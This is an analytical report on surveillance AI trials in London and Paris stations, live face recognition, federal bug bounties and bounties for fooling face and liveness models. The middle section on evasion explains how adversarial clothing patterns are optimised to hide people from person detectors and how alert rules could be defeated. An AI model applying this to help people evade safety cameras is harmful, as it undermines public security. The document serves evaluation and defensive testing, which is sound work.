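TfL chose Willesden Green because it is a busy station with few staff. *Smart Stations*, TfL's end-of-trial review, describes software supplied through Virgin Media O2 that used the station's existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old. TfL redacted the number of cameras, but its account of a fault mentions 24. TfL chose 11 of 77 possible uses, including detecting unauthorised access, people on the track, unattended items and fare evasion. The software did not recognise faces. For most of these events, it showed an alert on a supervisor's screen, and the supervisor could mark the alert as valid, valid but needing no action, or invalid.

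The system generated more than 44,000 alerts in the year. Over 26,000 concerned fare evasion, and TfL had agreed with the unions not to send these to station staff because of concerns about violence. Supervisors received more than 19,000 alerts, or about 55 a day. Apart from fare evasion, the alerts were spread unevenly across the main types.

| Event | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Just over 7,000 |
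| Person over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| Person on a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bicycle or e-scooter | 644 |
| Stranded passenger | 127 |
| Unattended item | 76 |
| Arms raised | 66 |
| Wheelchair | 59 |
| Weapon | 6 |

These counts include the events that staff staged, so they do not show how often each thing happened in normal service.

Supervisors acknowledged over 60% of their alerts, and TfL reports that only 1% of alerts were invalid. The 1% figure is hard to accept, since bicycles and scooters alone accounted for about 3% of the alerts sent to supervisors, and TfL switched this category off because it produced so many false alerts. The software could not tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter. Staff must have left many of these errors unmarked or recorded them as valid.

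Correct alerts could be a nuisance too. The software accurately detected dropped newspapers and paper cups, but these alerts annoyed staff so much that TfL disabled the litter alert. TfL also stopped monitoring one platform gate, where the software raised a useless alert whenever a driver walked through after emptying a train.

The 1% is a share of alerts, so it excludes events the software missed. TfL watched several hours of recordings to find missed fare evasion, then used what it found to retrain the software. The number of alerts then rose steeply, which suggests that the earlier version had missed a great deal, but TfL did not publish a miss rate for either version. The monthly totals therefore partly reflect changes in the software, so they are a poor guide to whether fare evasion increased.

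Equipment and connection problems, rather than the model, caused some of the missed alerts. A failed graphics processor stopped expected alerts from appearing, and the system was once offline for several days because its mobile data allowance had run out. Bright sunlight also caused errors. A supervisor who sees no alerts can't tell from that alone whether the station is quiet, the system is broken or somebody has replaced the camera feed. TfL responded by adding reports on which cameras were online and how many frames per second the software was processing.

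### What the staged events tested

Before switching on each type of alert, TfL staged the event at the station, outside operating hours if it was dangerous. In one test, a staff member walked down the stairs and fell, and the software changed the box around that person from green to red. A firearms officer from British Transport Police (BTP), which polices the railways, held a machete and a handgun in different parts of the station.

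TfL was pleased with the weapon tests, considering the picture quality. The software raised six weapon alerts during the trial and TfL knew of no real incident, so all six presumably came from the tests. But TfL did not report how many times the officer carried a weapon past a camera, so the detection rate cannot be calculated.

The staged events were also training material. Staff spent many days acting out the behaviour the software was meant to detect, and TfL found that more examples improved the models. If the test scenes had the same actors, objects and camera positions as the training scenes, good results would show only that the software could recognise scenes it had already been trained on. To find out whether it could recognise new ones, TfL would have had to reserve some people, weapons and locations for the final test.

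TfL did not have enough training data to detect acts of aggression, so it used a simpler sign, raised arms. This gave staff a way to call for help if they could not use their radios. The system would not detect an attacker who kept their arms down.

Weapon detection worked less well in an unplanned test in Cannes. The town tried different software at its 2024 film festival, where police officers were carrying their own guns. The software missed some of these guns, particularly those held close to the body, and raised false alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose. It did better at later events, after the town used lower cameras and adjusted the settings, and detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol. The BTP officer had held the weapons in plain view, and neither place reported testing a deliberately hidden weapon.

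Fare evaders at Willesden Green came closest to trying to avoid detection, but they were trying to avoid paying, not to evade the software. Nobody stopped them at the gate in response to the alerts, so they had little reason to change their behaviour. Later in the trial, TfL began unblurring their faces so that inspectors could identify repeat offenders. The trial ended before TfL could build any cases, so it never found out whether people would adapt once the alerts had consequences.

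### False alerts in Paris

France kept better records of false alerts in its trial. A law passed for the Olympics let the police and transport operators use software to detect certain events in camera footage without identifying anybody. It also set up an evaluation committee, chaired by Christian Vigouroux. SNCF, the national railway, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, used the software with their existing cameras to look for people in forbidden areas, abandoned objects, dense crowds and sudden crowd movements. Each could analyse at most about 300 video streams at once. RATP changed its selection of cameras every two or three days and covered 830 cameras in 48 stations during the Olympics.

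RATP's results for the Olympics varied greatly by task:

| Task | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share false | Useful to security staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 21% | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 78% | 2 |
| Dense crowd | 305 | 41 | 12% | 1 |

An alert counted as correct if the event met the rule, even if the event was harmless, such as a maintenance worker walking on the track. This is why few correct alerts were useful. Of RATP's 2,085 alerts, 14 mattered to security staff, or about one in 150.

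SNCF had the same trouble with abandoned objects. It received 270 alerts for them during the Olympics, of which 168 were false. In 94 of the false alerts the software had flagged station furniture, and in 35 it had reacted to effects such as reflections, puddles and changes in the light. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning and maintenance equipment. That left 21 objects worth checking, or one alert in 13. Across all the events where SNCF used the software, about two-thirds of the alerts for abandoned objects were false, compared with about a quarter of those for people in forbidden areas.

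Abandoned objects are difficult to detect because the software has to recognise an object and also decide that nobody is with it. It may treat an attended bag as abandoned if the owner is standing just outside the picture or sitting with their legs hidden behind the luggage. It also missed some owners because their clothes were close in colour to the floor or wall. If a stranger stops beside an abandoned bag, the software may treat them as the owner because it cannot identify people. It worked best when the area around the object was empty, which is unusual in a busy station.

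The main difficulty in detecting people in forbidden areas was perspective. In a flat camera image, the head and shoulders of a person standing safely on the platform could overlap the track, so operators had to draw the detection zone carefully to exclude such cases. A dense crowd could also hide someone who was in the zone.

A low number of false alerts can be meaningless because the results depend so much on the settings. RATP set the speed threshold for detecting sudden crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. All five of SNCF's alerts for dense crowds were correct, but with so few alerts, the true share of correct ones could be as low as 55%.

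### The tests that the committee wanted

To find events the software missed, someone has to watch the same footage, or a sample of it, and compare it with the alerts. The committee asked for such sampling several times, but only some operators did any, and only occasionally. SNCF checked its incident log afterwards and found no event of the relevant kind that its configured cameras should have caught. During crowding trouble at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, for example, none of the cameras set to measure density had a view of an overcrowded area. The log check is weak evidence that the software missed little, because the log contains only what people noticed and reported.

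The committee would also have liked staff to stage events under real conditions by abandoning a bag, starting a simulated fire or entering a forbidden area. Such tests would have been cheap. If staff had left 60 bags in various places and the software had found them all, the committee could have been 95% confident that it would miss less than about 5% of similar bags.

The nearest equivalent happened by accident at the Olympic rowing venue outside Paris, when two police patrols walked into a closed zone and the software detected both. At the committee's request, the police later confirmed that no other patrol had been there that day. However, two detections out of two are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22%.

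The software also had little chance to be useful during the Olympics, because there were so many police and security staff around. Alerts led SNCF to intervene three times during the Games, each time because somebody was in a forbidden area. Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's national human rights commission, reports that members of parliament and the committee thought the software had not contributed significantly to the security of the Games.

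The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or dropping it. It saw several arguments for extending the trial, including that all the users had welcomed the technology. The lower house, the Assemblée nationale, called the software interesting in a report but considered it too early for a verdict because of how the trial had been run. It returned to the subject when it examined a bill for the 2030 Winter Games, which raised the question of using the software there. A longer trial would settle little if the operators again counted false alerts but neglected events the software missed.

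Between them, the London and Paris trials left large gaps:

| Does the software detect... | Willesden Green | Paris stations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events? | Often, but TfL published no miss rate | Operators counted false alerts by task but hardly measured misses |
| Staged events? | In some tests, but TfL did not publish the number of attempts | Operators did not stage the tests the committee wanted |
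| People trying to evade it? | No test reported | No test reported |

### Patterns that hide a person

Most evidence on deliberate evasion comes from research on person detectors, models that draw a box around each person in a picture. Researchers have designed patterns that, when printed on a board or clothing, lower a detector's confidence that a person is present. The method resembles the one for misleading face matchers, except that the attacker wants the software to find nobody.

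Let p be the pattern, x a picture of people, and T a random change in how the pattern appears. Let s(x, T(p)) be the score that the detector gives to a person wearing the changed pattern. A computer adjusts p to make this sum as small as possible:

average of s(x, T(p)) over many x and T + λ × V(p)

The first term is the detector's average confidence. Averaging over random positions, rotations, brightness, contrast and noise favours a pattern that will still work when printed and worn by someone walking around. V, the total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so including it with weight λ favours smoother patterns. A distant camera would blur very fine detail anyway.

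Suppose the detector reports a person whenever the score is at least 0.5. If the pattern lowers somebody's score from 0.9 to 0.4, the detector draws no box around them. The tracking software then can't follow them, and they don't trigger rules about crossing a line or entering a zone. The recording still shows them clearly, so an operator who is watching could see them.

The earliest patterns for this purpose, from 2019, were flat patches. According to *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), researchers extended them in 2022 by repeating the pattern across a whole garment, so that part of it faces the camera from any side. They also simulated how cloth bends, since a fold can distort a pattern that works on a flat board.

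More recent work concentrates on making the clothes look natural and work in varied conditions. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds a camouflage pattern from small tiles that a computer can adjust and rearrange separately. The researchers optimised it on 3D renderings with different viewpoints, distances, lighting and backgrounds. It succeeded 86.2% of the time on average across several detectors, more than earlier methods. The pattern also worked at various distances and angles when made into real clothing. Looking natural is important in a station, where staff might notice a passenger wearing a garish board but would probably ignore one in camouflage.

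### Moving people and several cameras

A success rate for single pictures does not translate directly to video, because a camera gets many chances to detect somebody who walks past. At 25 frames a second, a pattern that hides its wearer in 86.2% of frames would hide them for a whole second with probability 0.862^25, or about 2.4%, if the frames were independent. Frames are far from independent, since a person barely moves between one and the next, and a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next. The true chance lies between 2.4% and 86.2%, and only a test on video can narrow that range. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) addresses this problem by optimising the clothing over whole video sequences.

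How long the person has to stay hidden depends on the alert rule. If a brief detection in a forbidden area is enough to raise an alert, the pattern has to work almost all the time. A rule with a timer may be easier to defeat. At Willesden Green, a person had to be over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds to trigger an alert, and the count might restart each time the detector lost them, unless the tracking software could link the separate detections.

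Extra cameras help if they fail at different times. If a pattern hid someone from each of three cameras 86.2% of the time, and the cameras failed independently, it would hide them from all three 64% of the time. Three cameras running the same detector would give less protection, because a pattern that defeats the detector from one angle probably defeats it from others. Using a different detector on some of the cameras should help more, although a pattern made for one detector can also work on another, as happens with face matchers.

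Developers can also try to make the detector more robust by training it on pictures of people wearing adversarial patterns, or by adding software that finds and masks suspicious patches before the detector examines the picture. Masking is less promising against a full outfit than against a small patch, because it would also remove most of the person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested various defences, both digitally and with real garments, and found that the same clothes could defeat several of them. A claim that a product resists adversarial patches is therefore little evidence that it resists adversarial clothing, unless the tests included clothing.

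The French results suggest that hiding a person from the detector could prevent an alert about someone on the track but trigger one about luggage. When the software failed to detect passengers whose clothes matched the floor, it raised an alert about their luggage. Someone wearing an adversarial jacket while sitting beside a bag might trigger the same alert.

It is uncertain how well these patterns would work in a real station. An attacker would usually not have the operator's software and would have to rely on a pattern developed on another model also working on the operator's. Old analogue cameras might blur the pattern until it stopped working, though they would also give the detector a worse picture of the person. An operator could test the patterns by having volunteers walk the same routes in ordinary clothes, clothes with a random pattern and clothes with an adversarial pattern. The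 random pattern is a necessary control because any busy print might lower the detector's score a little.

People may be able to evade video analytics without special clothing. At Willesden Green, the images were so poor that TfL had to limit many alerts to marked regions of the picture, and the software was unlikely to detect anything outside those regions. In Paris, a crowd was enough to hide people. An operator who wants to know how easy the system is to evade should test unmarked regions and crowds before buying adversarial jackets.

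### Face recognition at London stations

An even simpler option for someone wanted by the police is to avoid the cameras, if they know where the cameras will be. BTP began a trial of live face recognition at London Bridge station on 11 February 2026 and said it would publish the dates and places of all deployments in advance, according to Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026). The force also puts up signs at the site. This openness is a safeguard for the public, but it means that the trial could not measure how well the system finds people who try to avoid it.

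The system compares each face with a watchlist (1:N matching), typically of several hundred to a few thousand people, according to British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026). If the software finds a possible match, an officer or trained member of staff compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. According to the policy, the system may miss more people on the list and raise more false alerts in busier areas.

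In six months, the trial scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that it produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The false match had occurred by June, when the trial had scanned 330,000 faces without a correct alert, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology.

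One false alert in half a million faces is a very good result. With a watchlist of 1,000 people, it would mean one error in about 500 million comparisons. The lack of correct alerts is much harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many people on the list walked past. If three did, the chance of no alert would be less than 1% (0.2^3) for a system that recognised 80% of such people, and about 51% (0.8^3) for one that recognised only 20%. So either hardly anybody on the list came through, or the system often failed to recognise them.

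The first explanation is plausible. TfL says the watchlist is limited to people linked to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault, and EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* reports BTP's statement that it had deliberately set a high threshold for whom it was looking for. People on the list may also have read the published schedule and used another station. In August, before the results for the first six months were reported, British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* announced an extension of the trial to November and into Underground stations, starting at Victoria.

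A staged test could distinguish between these explanations, which more scanning will not do. The force could add volunteers to the watchlist and have them walk through with the crowd at quiet and busy times. If some of them wore caps or surgical masks, or kept their heads down, the test would also begin to measure evasion. The reported results include no figure for evasion.

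## Hack DHS: paying vetted researchers to find flaws

A rail operator or police force can test its cameras with volunteers, but it may have nobody who can find flaws in the websites and databases behind them. A bug bounty lets it pay outsiders to look for them. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA and CBP, launched Hack DHS in December 2021. It is the bounty most closely related to US airport checks, but no public record shows that it has ever covered a face-matching system.

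### From scope to repair

CISA (2024) runs a reporting platform that civilian federal agencies can use for bounties. The agency supplies the money and chooses the systems, and the platform helps it write the rules, find researchers and pay them. A federal bounty usually goes through these steps:

1. The agency lists the systems that researchers may test. Anything not on the list is out of scope.
2. It publishes rules on permitted methods, the testing dates and a table of payments.
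3. Researchers register and, in a vetted programme, pass a background check. They then have permission to test within the rules.
4. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, with enough evidence for somebody else to reproduce it.
5. Staff or a contractor check that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it.
6. They rate its severity from P1, the most serious, to P5.
7. The agency pays the researcher according to that rating.
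8. The system's owner repairs the flaw.
9. The agency decides whether and when to publish the details.

The bounty closes when the testing period ends or the money runs out. A researcher who finds a serious flaw the next day can still report it under the agency's disclosure policy, but usually won't be paid.

Bounty programs can pay researchers well before fixing the flaws they report. *TTS Bug Bounty Program* (2020) describes a bounty run by a technology office of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Researchers were paid an average of 15 days after submitting a report, while repairs took up to two months. According to CyberScoop, DHS planned to move faster, verifying each flaw within 48 hours and fixing it within 15 days, or having a plan by then for harder flaws.

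### From the Pentagon to DHS

The first federal bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016 on a few of the Defense Department's public websites. The department hired HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, to arrange background checks and sort the reports. The first report arrived within 13 minutes, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Hack the Department of Homeland Security Act of 2018* (2018), and 1,189 arrived in all.

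About 1,400 people registered, but only 250 reported anything. The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* counts 138 reports that were genuine and new, about 12% of the total. The Defense Department's earlier penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a system, had missed all 138 flaws.

The programme cost $150,000, or $1,087 per flaw, and about half of the total went on bounties. The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit. This comparison probably overstates the savings, because the $150,000 contract cost excludes the government team that stood by to make repairs, and the $1 million was the department's own estimate, not a bid from a firm.

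Roll Call's *Lawmakers Eye Cyber Bounties to Fix Bugs in Federal Networks* (2018) reported that the tax authority and GSA also had bug bounties by September 2018. That December, Congress passed the *SECURE Technology Act* (2018), which required DHS to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and to set up a pilot bounty within 180 days, with background checks for participants. The Act authorised $250,000 for the pilot.

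An earlier version of the bounty bill covered "Internet-facing information technology". The House Homeland Security Committee replaced this with the broader phrase "appropriate information systems", which the final law kept. The change matters for airports because the law allows a bounty on a passenger database or a checkpoint machine, though it does not require one. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides which systems are appropriate.

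### What Hack DHS found

Defense Daily's *DHS Launches Permanent Bug Bounty Program To Identify Cyber Vulnerabilities* reports that DHS made the programme permanent after a pilot under the 2018 law, but CISA calls Hack DHS itself a pilot. The programme had three phases, which Security Affairs' *DHS announces its ‘Hack DHS’ bug bounty program* outlined at the launch. DHS expected to finish them by September 2022, but the last ended in February 2023.

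| Phase | Plan | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote tests of some external systems | Over 450 researchers, 122 flaws (27 critical), $125,600 paid |
| 2 | A live event with researchers present | No separate totals |
| 3 | A review of lessons and plans for later bounties | No separate totals |

The participant and flaw counts for the first phase come from The Record's *First phase of 'Hack DHS' finds over 120 vulnerabilities*, and the payment figures come from CyberScoop. During that phase, DHS widened the search to include flaws caused by Log4j, common logging software in which researchers had just found a severe weakness.

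DHS offered between $500 and $5,000 per flaw and paid about $1,030 on average. If it paid at least $500 for each of the 95 less serious flaws, it had at most $78,100 left for the 27 critical ones, or about $2,900 each, well below the maximum. Critics of bounties worry that an unscrupulous researcher could sell a flaw for far more than $5,000 on the black market. The researcher could have done that without a bounty programme too, so the low price is a better argument for paying more than for closing the programme.

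More than 500 researchers took part over the three phases. The only flaw CISA describes would have let someone bypass security on the department's official website and possibly send messages from its email addresses. A false message from a real DHS address could do considerable harm, for example by persuading an airline to hand over passenger data, but it would not by itself get an impostor through a checkpoint.

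The 2018 law required the department to give four congressional committees a much fuller account of the pilot, including how many people registered, qualified, reported flaws and were paid. It also had to report how severe the flaws were, how many remained unfixed and how long repairs took. Without comparable figures for Hack DHS, outsiders cannot tell whether the department met its 15-day target.

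### Whether it covered face matching

The first phase covered only external systems. The Department of Homeland Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* is similarly limited to reports on systems, applications and websites that anyone can reach over the internet. It probably covers the web services behind CBP's phone app, but an outsider cannot reach a CAT-2 unit at a checkpoint over the internet.

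U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has also bought bounty services separately. On 2 July 2021, its *Notice of Intent to a Sole Source 20120957* (2021) announced that the agency planned to hire Synack, which has its own pool of researchers, without competitive bidding. Other firms had until 6 July, after a holiday weekend, to respond. According to an undated Defense Daily report that may concern the same purchase, CBP's reason was that Synack was the only bounty provider with advance authorisation to test on the three largest commercial cloud services.

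CBP's face-matching service runs in the cloud, so a contract of this kind could include it, but neither document names the service. HigherGov's *Bug Bounty Synack* (2026) lists a forecast, published in May 2026, of a new five-year CBP contract worth between $500,000 and $1 million. The forecast says only that the work will help secure IT systems, and it does not show that CBP signed the contract.

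In August 2023, Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, told the hacker conference DEF CON that Hack DHS would expand to artificial intelligence, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS chief Mayorkas helps open Def Con* (2023). His stated concerns were about generative AI. No public record shows that the expansion reached face matching or produced any results, that Hack DHS began a new phase in 2025 or 2026, or that any bounty covered a TSA or CBP biometric system. A private bounty could have covered one without the public knowing.

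Other federal bounties have continued. On a page last reviewed in November 2025, CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare health programme, describes a bounty and a disclosure policy open all year. Such programmes can depend heavily on their suppliers. In an undated notice, the General Services Administration proposed extending the contract of EnDyna, which runs the federal reporting platform, because no other firm could take over without interrupting the service.

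### Bounty, open policy or hired testers

| | Bug bounty | Open disclosure policy | Contracted penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A price per valid flaw, plus platform fees and staff time | Staff time, usually no payments | An agreed fee, whatever the testers find |
| Coverage | Many people, who choose where to look within the scope | Anyone who happens to look, at any time | A small team following an agreed plan |
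| Secrecy | Rules bind the participants, who may number hundreds | The owner has least control over who finds a flaw | A contract binds a few named people |

Money attracts people who would not otherwise have taken part. In 2022, the Defense Department's seven-day Hack U.S. bounty drew 648 reports from 267 people, according to Security Affairs' *US DoD announced the results of the Hack US bug bounty challenge*. Of those people, 139 had never used the department's disclosure policy, although it was open to all of them. The department paid $75,000 for reports and $35,000 in bonuses.

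The drawback is that nobody knows what bounty hunters left unexamined. A hired team can list what it tried, so if it finds no flaw in the login page, that is some evidence the page is secure. If 450 bounty hunters report no flaw there, the page may be secure, or they may all have looked elsewhere for flaws that were easier to get paid for.

Duplicate reports can help here, although agencies tend to treat them as waste. Suppose two groups test the same system independently. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second group found 20 of the first group's 40, or half, so its 30 flaws are probably about half of all those present:

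40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

Together the groups found 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. DHS could make a similar rough estimate from its own records, but it has not published the number of duplicate reports.

A contracted test is the better place to start for a checkpoint system. The testers can work on the internal network and the machine itself, and the agency can limit knowledge of a flaw to a few people until it has updated every unit. A bounty is more useful for the websites where travellers enrol and airlines submit data, because strangers can already attack those sites.

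### What permission covers

A safe harbour is a promise that researchers who follow the rules will not be prosecuted or sued for their testing. The SECURE Technology Act requires DHS to consult the Attorney General on how to protect participants from the main federal computer crime law and from civil suits. The protection covers only "specific activities authorized" under the programme, so a researcher who breaks the rules may lose it.

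The exclusions are broad. The *Vulnerability disclosure policy* of get.gov, the federal service that registers .gov addresses, rules out deceiving staff and physical testing, including following somebody through an open door. The Secret Service, another part of DHS, authorises tests only on the web domains it lists and excludes systems that contractors operate for the department.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an in-scope enrolment website and uses it to create a clearly labelled test record. The safe harbour may cover this if the rules allow changes to data. It would not cover printing a matching identity card and showing it to a TSA officer. That is no longer a computer test, and separate federal laws forbid using false identity documents and entering the secure area of an airport by false pretences. The website's owner cannot waive those laws, so only an authorised covert tester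 could do that.

Contractors' systems are the other large gap, because DHS cannot authorise tests of systems it doesn't own, such as FlyCASS. A House bill, the *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2025* (Congress, 2025), would require certain federal contractors to have vulnerability disclosure policies. That could give researchers a lawful way to report flaws in a checkpoint vendor's systems.

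### Reports written with AI

Bug bounties attracted poor reports long before people used chatbots to write them. GSA's programme received more than 280 reports in its first quarter, in 2017, of which about 40 (14%) were valid. *TTS Bug Bounty Program* attributes the rush to press coverage and to systems that no outsider had examined before. The programme then received 60 or fewer reports a quarter, which a small team could handle.

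Language models have since made it almost effortless to write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist. The developers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Their leader, Daniel Stenberg, said that the share of valid reports had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. If each report takes two hours to check, a fall from 15% to 5% raises the time needed to find one real flaw from about 13 hours to 40.

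Yet curl also gained from AI. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, and the developers fixed dozens, most of them minor. Earlier that year, an automated tester built by the company XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking of bounty hunters. XBOW's staff checked its reports before submitting them. In both cases, someone with a reputation to protect was responsible for the reports, which was seldom true of the flood of reports that curl received. Models have improved since, so the share of valid reports may have recovered.

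Hack DHS paid $125,600 for 122 flaws. If AI tools had helped researchers find ten times as many at the same average price, the bill would have been about $1.26 million, or the same budget would have covered only a tenth of the flaws. Repairs would be even harder to scale up than payments. An agency that learns of 1,220 flaws and can fix 200 a month will still have 20 unfixed after six months, and an attacker with the same tools may have found those by then. DHS has not published figures on AI-assisted reports, so it is unclear how much AI tools have already increased the number of flaws reported to it.

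### The case for and against vetting

Vetting gives DHS each participant's real name and lets it exclude anyone with a record of misusing access. It probably also reduces poor reports, since researchers who have passed a background check could lose their place in the programme. Testing looks much like an attack, so a list of approved testers helps defenders tell the two apart.

Vetting does little to protect a public website from criminals, who can attack it without registering. But it may exclude skilled people who live abroad, have an old conviction or don't want DHS to hold a file on them. The U.S. Digital Service reports that using HackerOne as an intermediary calmed hackers' fears that the Pentagon was building a database of them. DHS runs the border and screens travellers, so some foreign researchers probably trust it even less than the Pentagon.

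Nobody has published a comparison of vetted and unvetted researchers on the same systems, so the number of flaws missed by excluding unvetted researchers is unknown. The open disclosure policy reduces that number, because people whom Hack DHS turns away can still report what they find. But they are not paid for these reports, and the many newcomers to Hack U.S. suggest that some people will not look for flaws without a reward.

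Vetting is much easier to justify when the programme gives researchers access that outsiders lack, such as an internal account, source code or a checkpoint machine. DHS could pay anyone who finds flaws in its public websites, as far as the law on payments allows, and require background checks only for researchers who receive special access. A small vetted group could then test a spare CAT-2 unit, loaded with fictitious passenger records, at the Maryland facility where the department already tests identity products.

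## Bounties for fooling an AI model

Vetted researchers with a spare CAT-2 unit could look for ordinary software flaws under rules much like those of Hack DHS. These rules would work badly for attempts to fool the unit's face matcher. A conventional bounty pays for a flaw that others can reproduce and the owner can repair, and many model errors don't meet one or both of these conditions.

Suitable text in the FlyCASS login page would produce the same result every time, and a programmer could remove the flaw by changing how the site built its database queries. A face matcher or liveness check, by contrast, has an error rate that developers can lower but rarely bring to zero. The same mask may fail nine times and pass on the tenth because the wearer turned slightly or the light changed. With no faulty line of code to correct, the developer can tighten the threshold, which rejects more honest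 travellers, or retrain the model on examples of the attack, which may also change its decisions about unrelated faces.

Some model errors are reproducible. A face matcher normally gives the same score each time it receives the same image file, so an error caused by an adversarial image file can be reproduced much like a software flaw. Results vary more in live attempts, where the camera, lighting and movements can differ, and with chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random.

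### Paying for persistence

Suppose each attempt to spoof a liveness check has an independent 2% chance of success. Someone who makes 100 attempts then has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If a bounty pays $30,000 for a single success and each attempt takes two minutes, that person could earn an average of about $26,000 for less than three and a half hours' work, without any new idea. If 1,000 people made 10 attempts each, about 180 of them would succeed at least once and be owed a prize. The organisers would learn only that the error rate was about 2%, which they could have measured themselves.

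Good products have this problem too. Paravision's liveness check accepted 1.7% of the attacks in the government's rally, and at that rate, 100 independent attempts would have an 82% chance of at least one success.

Requiring a minimum success rate mostly solves the problem. If an entrant must succeed in at least five of 10 attempts, an attack that works 2% of the time will qualify less than once in a million trials, while one that works 80% of the time will qualify in 99% of them.

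### FaceTec's spoof bounty

FaceTec, which sells liveness checks for phones and web browsers, has run a public bounty for fooling its software since October 2019. The prizes initially totaled $30,000 across three levels of attack. They now total $600,000 across five levels, and FaceTec's *Liveness Detection Security Report* (2023) lists equal shares for the browser, Android and iOS versions.

| Level | Type of attack | Prize per version | Attempts | Prizes paid |
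|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photos, videos and flat masks | $30,000 | Over 88,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 3D masks costing under $300 | $30,000 | Over 2,000 | 0 |
| 3 | Film-quality masks and wax figures | $40,000 | Over 1,000 | 0 |
| 4 | Tampering with the encrypted face data | $60,000 | About 5,000 (estimate) | 0 |
| 5 | Injected video | $40,000 | Over 14,000 | 0 |

The two winning attacks took place in mid-2020 and used video. According to Biometric Update's *FaceTec triples scope and payout in Spoof Bounty*, FaceTec retrained its neural networks to detect them. The article puts each payment at $30,000, though that was the entire prize fund when the programme began.

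The Level 1 record is fairly good evidence that simple attacks rarely work. If one attempt in 10,000 had succeeded, there would have been about nine successes. But the number of prizes may not equal the number of successes, since a winner could have repeated the same trick many times before claiming a prize. FaceTec told Biometric Update that about 10,000 people had taken part and that its software had resisted more than 130,000 attacks, or roughly 13 per person. Many participants were probably just curious and held up a photograph.

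The figures for expensive masks are less informative. A thousand independent failures would put the true success rate below about 0.3%. But if the attempts used only 10 different masks, they might provide little more evidence than 10 failures, which are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. FaceTec did not publish the number of masks.

FaceTec also controls the test. Entrants use an app that FaceTec runs under its own terms, and the company counts the attempts and reports the results. Its published accounts mention no outside judge. The five levels come from a scale on Liveness.com, a website that FaceTec launched, according to Biometric Update's *FaceTec biometric liveness detection spoof bounty program expands to five levels*. But the company made the test harder for itself in one respect. Its chief executive, Kevin Alan Tussy, said in FindBiometrics' *Deep dive into the 100k biometric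 spoof bounty* that the bounty has no timed lockouts, unlike most customers' systems.

The company wrote in its 2023 report that its software was performing a billion checks a year "with no reports of fraud". This is weak evidence, because an impostor who passes a liveness check looks like an ordinary user in the records, and customers can report only the frauds they notice.

Tussy once complained that for-profit laboratories narrow their tests until enough vendors can pass. FaceTec now advertises laboratory results alongside the bounty, including a test in which BixeLab tried 48 injection attacks and the software rejected them all. The true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 6%, but the result comes from an outside tester and the number of attempts is known. FaceTec also calls its bounty the only one in the industry and says that other vendors lack one because they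 do not trust their own security claims. Another explanation is that a vendor whose software has a low but non-zero error rate does not want to pay someone who gets through by luck.

### Contests to find bias

Twitter avoided that difficulty in 2021 by rewarding evidence of a pattern instead of a single error. Its contest concerned a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in a picture. Twitter had used the model to crop images. Users had complained in 2020 that the crops favoured white faces, and Twitter's own study confirmed that the model treated groups unequally.

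Twitter gave entrants the model and the cropping code, and appointed four judges. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* explains that the scoring rules assigned different points to different types of harm, and that judges assessed each entrant's reasoning as well as their code. The amount of damage and the number of users affected also counted, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

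Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500, half of the total prize money (The Next Web, 2021). He used a counterfactual method, which changes one feature of a picture and measures how the model's output changes. The model tended to favour faces that were slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned. Other prizewinners found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. One prize went to an adversarial method that prevented cropping by adding a border to the picture.

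Several entries identified similar harms. An ordinary bounty would reject the later ones as duplicates, but a second result from different pictures makes a statistical finding more credible. For instance, Verő's *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive* used photographs of homes at different income levels and found a preference for expensive objects but also for cheap rooms. Further tests would be needed to establish whether this mixed result reflected income or something else in the pictures.

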